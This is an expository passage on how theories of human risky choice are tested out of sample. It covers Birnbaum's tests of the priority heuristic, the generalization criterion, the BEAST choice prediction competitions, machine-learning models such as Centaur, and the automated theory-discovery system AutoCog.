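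Birnbaum (2008), in *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic*, built pairs of gambles that avoided the exceptions defenders of the priority heuristic had by then proposed. In each pair, neither gamble dominated the other, the two shared no outcome with the same probability, and their averages were close. In one pair, the cautious gamble gave an 80% chance of $66, a 10% chance of $8 and a 10% chance of $7. The bold one gave a 60% chance of $92, a 10% chance of $90 and a 30% chance of $7. The heuristic predicts that people will choose the cautious gamble, because it has the smaller chance of paying only $7. Of the 167 students, who each saw the pair twice, 120 chose the bold gamble both times and 15 chose the cautious one both times. The heuristic predicted the majority's choice in one of the eight choices in the main experiment.

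A second experiment tested the idea that people stop at the first large difference. The cautious gamble paid $50 or $20 and the bold one paid $100 or $5, with the same chance of the better prize in both. Their average payoffs never differed by more than a factor of two. The smallest prizes differ by $15, more than a tenth of $100, so the heuristic predicts that people will choose the cautious gamble whatever the chance of the better prize. But the share who preferred it ranged from 24% to 87% depending on that chance, and was lowest when the chance was 90%.

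Birnbaum concluded that such heuristics had described data that predated them, but had not yet predicted the results of new experiments designed to test them. It is also somewhat unclear what the priority heuristic implies beyond simple gambles. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* notes that nobody had formally defined the heuristic's "minimum outcome" for gambles that mix gains and losses.

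### Predicting other conditions

How demanding an out-of-sample test is depends on what the researchers hold back. In the toy model of the gambler's fallacy, they could estimate *d* from half of a group of gamblers and predict the choices of the other half. They could also estimate it from runs of up to four reds and predict what people will do after ten. With *d* = 0.03, the model implies that 20% will predict another red. The second test is harder, because the straight line may not extend that far.

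In *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, Busemeyer and Wang (2000) recommend fitting every model in one set of conditions, then using the same parameters to predict behaviour in different conditions, chosen so that the models make different predictions. (This is Yi-Min Wang, not the Wang of the question-order model.) They argue that splitting the data at random does little once samples are large, because the two halves are then nearly identical. The model that fits one half best will almost certainly predict the other half best, even if it would do badly in other conditions.

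They illustrate this with an experiment in which students chose between risky actions under 29 combinations of payoffs and probabilities. They fitted a model to the students' choices and used it to generate artificial data, so that they knew the true model. They then fitted three simpler or more flexible models to the 17 combinations with small and medium payoffs and used them to predict the 12 with large payoffs. The table gives each model's error compared with the true model (lower is better). The figures for the fitted choices include Akaike's penalty for extra parameters.

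| Model | Error on small and medium payoffs (fitted) | Error on large payoffs (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Six parameters, wrong principle | 45 | 74,216 |
| Two parameters, right principle | 177 | 272 |
| One parameter, wrong principle | 841 | 6,420 |

The "right principle" is that people find it harder to tell two options apart when the payoffs vary more. The two-parameter model contains this principle but wrongly assumes that people value each extra dollar equally. It still predicted far better than the six-parameter model, which had fitted best. Real experiments rarely give such a clear result, because the criterion assumes that people's parameters stay the same from one condition to the next. If widening the range of gains makes people more averse to losses, as decision by sampling implies, a model with a fixed loss-aversion parameter will predict badly even if the rest of it is right.

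*Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* applied the criterion to eight models, using two card games in which players learn from wins and losses. For each model, it estimated each player's parameters from one game and used them to predict the same player's choices in the other.

Neither kind of test requires a theory to imply anything surprising. Both score a model by its average error over many problems, so it can win by being slightly closer on most of them without implying any result that its rivals exclude. A few problems can be enough to test a new phenomenon deduced from a theory. For example, cumulative prospect theory, whatever its parameters, rules out a majority choosing the dominated gamble in Birnbaum's problems, so a handful of them counted against it. In a contest made up of ordinary gambles, the same failure would barely change its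 score.

### The choice prediction competitions

Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and colleagues ran open competitions to predict unseen choices in 2015 and 2018. They began with 14 known anomalies, or patterns of choice that contradict the rule of picking the highest average payoff. These include the Allais choices, the St. Petersburg paradox (people will pay only a little for a gamble whose average payoff is infinite) and the Ellsberg paradox (people prefer known chances to unknown ones). Separate theories explained many of these anomalies, and the organisers wanted one model that would explain them all and also predict new choices.

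*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules of the 2018 contest. Competitors received 210 pairs of gambles and the share of people who had chosen each gamble. They had to submit a model to predict the shares for 60 more pairs, which the organisers published only after the deadline. In some pairs, the chances for one gamble were unknown. People chose from each pair repeatedly, and in later rounds they chose after seeing earlier outcomes. All the pairs came from the same space of possible problems, so the contest tested out-of-sample prediction but not prediction on a new kind of task.

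The organisers also supplied a model of their own to beat, called BEAST (for "best estimate and sampling tools"). As *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* explains, it simulates 4,000 people, each of whom chooses gamble A if

(average of A − average of B) + (mental sample of A − mental sample of B) + noise > 0

The averages are estimates of each gamble's average payoff, and the mental sample is a handful of imagined outcomes. People may imagine outcomes with their true probabilities, as if all were equally likely, with the worst outcome in mind, or by considering only whether they win or lose.

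Suppose a person can take $3 for sure or a 10% chance of $32, and imagines three outcomes of the gamble before choosing. The gamble is worth $0.20 more on average. If she imagines outcomes with their true probabilities, there is a 73% chance that all three are nothing. The sample then favours the sure amount by $3, which outweighs the $0.20, so she takes it, ignoring noise. If she treats winning and losing as equally likely, the chance that she imagines no win falls to 12.5%, and she will usually gamble. BEAST assumes that people rely more on true probabilities once they have seen outcomes. It therefore predicts that people will gamble on rare prizes when they read about them and neglect them after experience, without using a curve that distorts probabilities.

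*On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* uses the 2015 competition as evidence that a research community can keep one set of assumptions for decades even when others would predict better. It argues that an open contest admits models built on those other assumptions. The organisers made sure the 2015 problems included the patterns that prospect theory describes, but they also wrote BEAST.

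Twenty teams submitted models in 2018. Each model's score was the number of people we would have to watch make a choice for their average choice to predict the next person's as accurately as the model did. The winner, a machine-learning program from a team at Princeton and Berkeley, scored 23.7. Its inputs included BEAST's forecasts and features based on BEAST's assumptions. A purely behavioural model, heavily based on BEAST, came second with 22.7. Fourteen entries did not predict significantly worse than the winner. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th, with 15.2.

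Plonsky and colleagues later compared BEAST with older theories on choices made without feedback between gambles with known chances, the kind of choice the older theories were built to explain. They fitted each theory to 182 problems and used it to predict choices in 48 others. They then gave each theory's forecasts to a machine-learning program as an extra input.

| Score (people) | Theory alone | With machine learning |
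|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, with random error | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Decision by sampling | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, without error | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.6 | 3.7 |

The score heavily penalizes theories that predict only which option most people will choose. If 60% of people choose a gamble and a theory predicts that everyone will, it is right about the majority but 40 percentage points off the true share. This explains much of the difference between the two versions of prospect theory. BEAST's lead over the version with random error comes from a fairer comparison, although BEAST was also fitted to choices with feedback and unknown probabilities.

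In the latest version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) call the winning combination BEAST-GB, after its gradient boosting algorithm. On two large data sets, it predicted better than neural networks trained on extensive data and better than dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted choices in experiments it was not trained on, and was more accurate than a direct carry-over of people's choices elsewhere. The theory was useful as an input even where it predicted poorly by itself.

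### Thirteen thousand pairs of gambles

A data set of 210 gamble pairs gives a flexible algorithm little to learn from. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) addresses this by training a neural network on artificial choices generated by BEAST, then adjusting it to real ones. Joshua Peterson, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues also collected more data by asking people online to choose between the gambles in more than 13,000 pairs.

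Researchers writing in *Science* in 2021 trained neural networks that were each limited to the form of one theory. One network could learn any curve for the value of money, and another could also learn a curve for the weight of probabilities. The curves they learned resembled those that economists and psychologists had proposed. But a network without such limits predicted better, so the theories were missing something. The best model that people could still interpret has two value curves and two weighting curves, and the pair of gambles on offer determines how much each curve counts. The model shows that people treat the same prize differently depending on the other gamble, but it doesn't explain why.

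Some of what a network learns may be specific to the people in its data. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* reports that when one gamble dominated the other, online participants' choices were closer to fifty-fifty than those of people in a laboratory study. A network trained on the laboratory choices predicted the online ones much better after the researchers added noise to its decisions. Inattention could therefore explain some of the apparent discovery, and it was also an issue in the dispute about Oprea's mirrors.

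The economists Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues compared how well economic theories and general-purpose learning algorithms transfer between data sets. The data came from experiments in which people stated the sure amount they considered equal to a gamble. The algorithms predicted better when training and testing used the same data set, but the economic theories predicted better when trained on some data sets and tested on another. An algorithm can learn that people in one experiment undervalue a certain gamble without learning anything that applies to other gambles.

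Theory has no such advantage when it cannot use the information people receive. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tested choices between gambles described in words, such as one that pays consistently but never a surprisingly large amount. Learning methods without behavioural theory predicted these choices better than methods built around BEAST, a behavioural model that uses exact prizes and probabilities.

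### Centaur

In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a model that extends the contest from gambles to psychology as a whole. They built it by further training Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on written transcripts of 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants outside the training data better than specialised cognitive models did. It also predicted behaviour in experiments outside the training data, some with a new cover story or a changed structure.

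Predicting a new experiment comes closer to the generalization criterion than predicting new people does, but a new experiment may still resemble the old ones. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, collect cases in which people behave differently in tasks closer to everyday life. In one, people told to memorise objects in a virtual home later recalled fewer of them than people who came across the same objects while searching for something. They want models that start from a theory and then predict behaviour in increasingly natural settings. They exclude systems like Centaur from this programme, but say these may help researchers design experiments.

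Jeffrey Bowers, who had made a similar complaint about Bayesian models, and several colleagues called Centaur "a model without a theory". They argued that it cannot be solving the tasks as people do, because it can do things no person can, such as recall very long lists of digits. Others suspect that Centaur relies on a participant's earlier answers, which it receives along with the task. People are often consistent, so those answers may be enough to forecast the next one. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some tasks or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur's forecasts got worse, but on some tasks they were still better than those of the cognitive models, which had the correct task built in.

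Binz and colleagues had already run one check that bears on the shortcut. They let Centaur complete whole experiments using its own earlier answers instead of a person's, so it had no participant's habits to copy. In several tasks, the results still resembled human behaviour. This does not answer Bowers, because similar behaviour need not have a similar cause. To explain behaviour, Binz and colleagues treat accurate forecasts as a means of finding theories. In a study of choices between products that experts had rated, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple verbal strategy missed. They then revised the strategy to cover these choices, which produced a model that people could read and that predicted about as well as Centaur.

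### What an accurate forecast leaves open

A theory can be a useful input to a forecasting algorithm without being true, so the success of BEAST-GB does not by itself show that people imagine small samples of outcomes. The 2018 winner's forecasts correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's, and Plonsky and colleagues suggest that BEAST's mechanisms can therefore explain what the winner predicts. But they also note that the type of algorithm used would do equally well if it received the opposite of BEAST's forecasts, with every 70% replaced by 30%. The algorithm needs only an input that separates the problems correctly, and would learn to reverse it. BEAST's own score is better evidence for the theory, since a reversed BEAST would have predicted very badly on its own.

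Even a theory that predicts choices well by itself may be wrong about how people make them. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* describes a rule in which people find the feature on which two options differ most and choose whichever option is better on that feature. People who follow this rule never work out what an option is worth, but under many conditions its predictions match those of theories in which people do. A contest held under those conditions would score the two kinds of theory alike, however many choices it included.

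A good forecast is still useful to a theorist because it shows how much there is to explain. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. A neural network predicted them better than the leading theories did, so the theories' errors were not all noise. The researchers then modified the network to make it interpretable, and found that how well people respond to an opponent depends on how complex the game is. That finding still needs an explanation, which has to be tested on a case where rival explanations make different predictions.

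The effect of feedback is such a case for BEAST. If people neglect rare prizes because they imagine only a small sample of outcomes, anything that makes them consider more outcomes should reduce the neglect. A curve fitted to the same choices, with no explanation behind it, gives no reason to expect this.

### Theories written by a machine

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoCog, a system that automates this step too. It starts with two rival theories, each written as a computer program. Language models design an experiment for which the two theories predict different results, recruit people online, compare the results with each theory's predictions, and rewrite the weaker theory. The cycle then repeats.

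Participants chose between two products rated by several experts of differing reliability. In one starting theory, take-the-best, people follow the most reliable expert who prefers one product to the other. In the other, weighted addition, they add up all the ratings, giving reliable experts more weight. After five cycles, with ten experiments and 250 participants, the best theory's average squared error had fallen from 0.093 to 0.0097.

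A language model is trained on a great deal of psychology, so it might only propose theories from its training data. To check this, Jagadish and colleagues had AutoCog study artificial participants who followed odd rules. It identified some of the rules within five cycles, including relying on the least reliable expert. Others, such as going against the majority, took 20 cycles, and even then it reproduced the behaviour without necessarily finding the rule. It also did worse when the artificial participants often answered at random.

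In a version with graded ratings, the system proposed that each extra point on an expert's scale matters less than the one before. The researchers preregistered the theory's distinctive predictions and confirmed them with new participants. These predictions were new in a stronger sense than forecasts of held-out choices, because neither starting theory implied the pattern and the new participants' data had not been used to develop the theory. The same idea appears in prospect theory, which applies it to money, so the language model may have taken it from there, but that does not affect the test.

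The run with simple yes-or-no ratings ended with two theories that explain people's choices differently. According to one, each person raises the experts' reliabilities to some power and uses the results as weights. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time recommends one product and two who are right 70% of the time recommend the other. With a power of 1, the weights are 0.9 against 1.4, so the person follows the pair. With a power of 10, they are 0.35 against 0.06, so the person follows the single expert. By varying only the power, the theory can therefore describe people who seem to follow the best expert, people who weigh all of them and people who just count recommendations.

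According to the other theory, each person switches between take-the-best and a version of weighted addition. The two theories can predict similar group averages, but they make different predictions for one person who sees the same pairs of products several times. If she uses a fixed power, her choices should vary mainly when the weights on the two sides are close. If she switches between strategies, her choices should also vary when the weights are far apart, as long as the most reliable expert disagrees with the rest.
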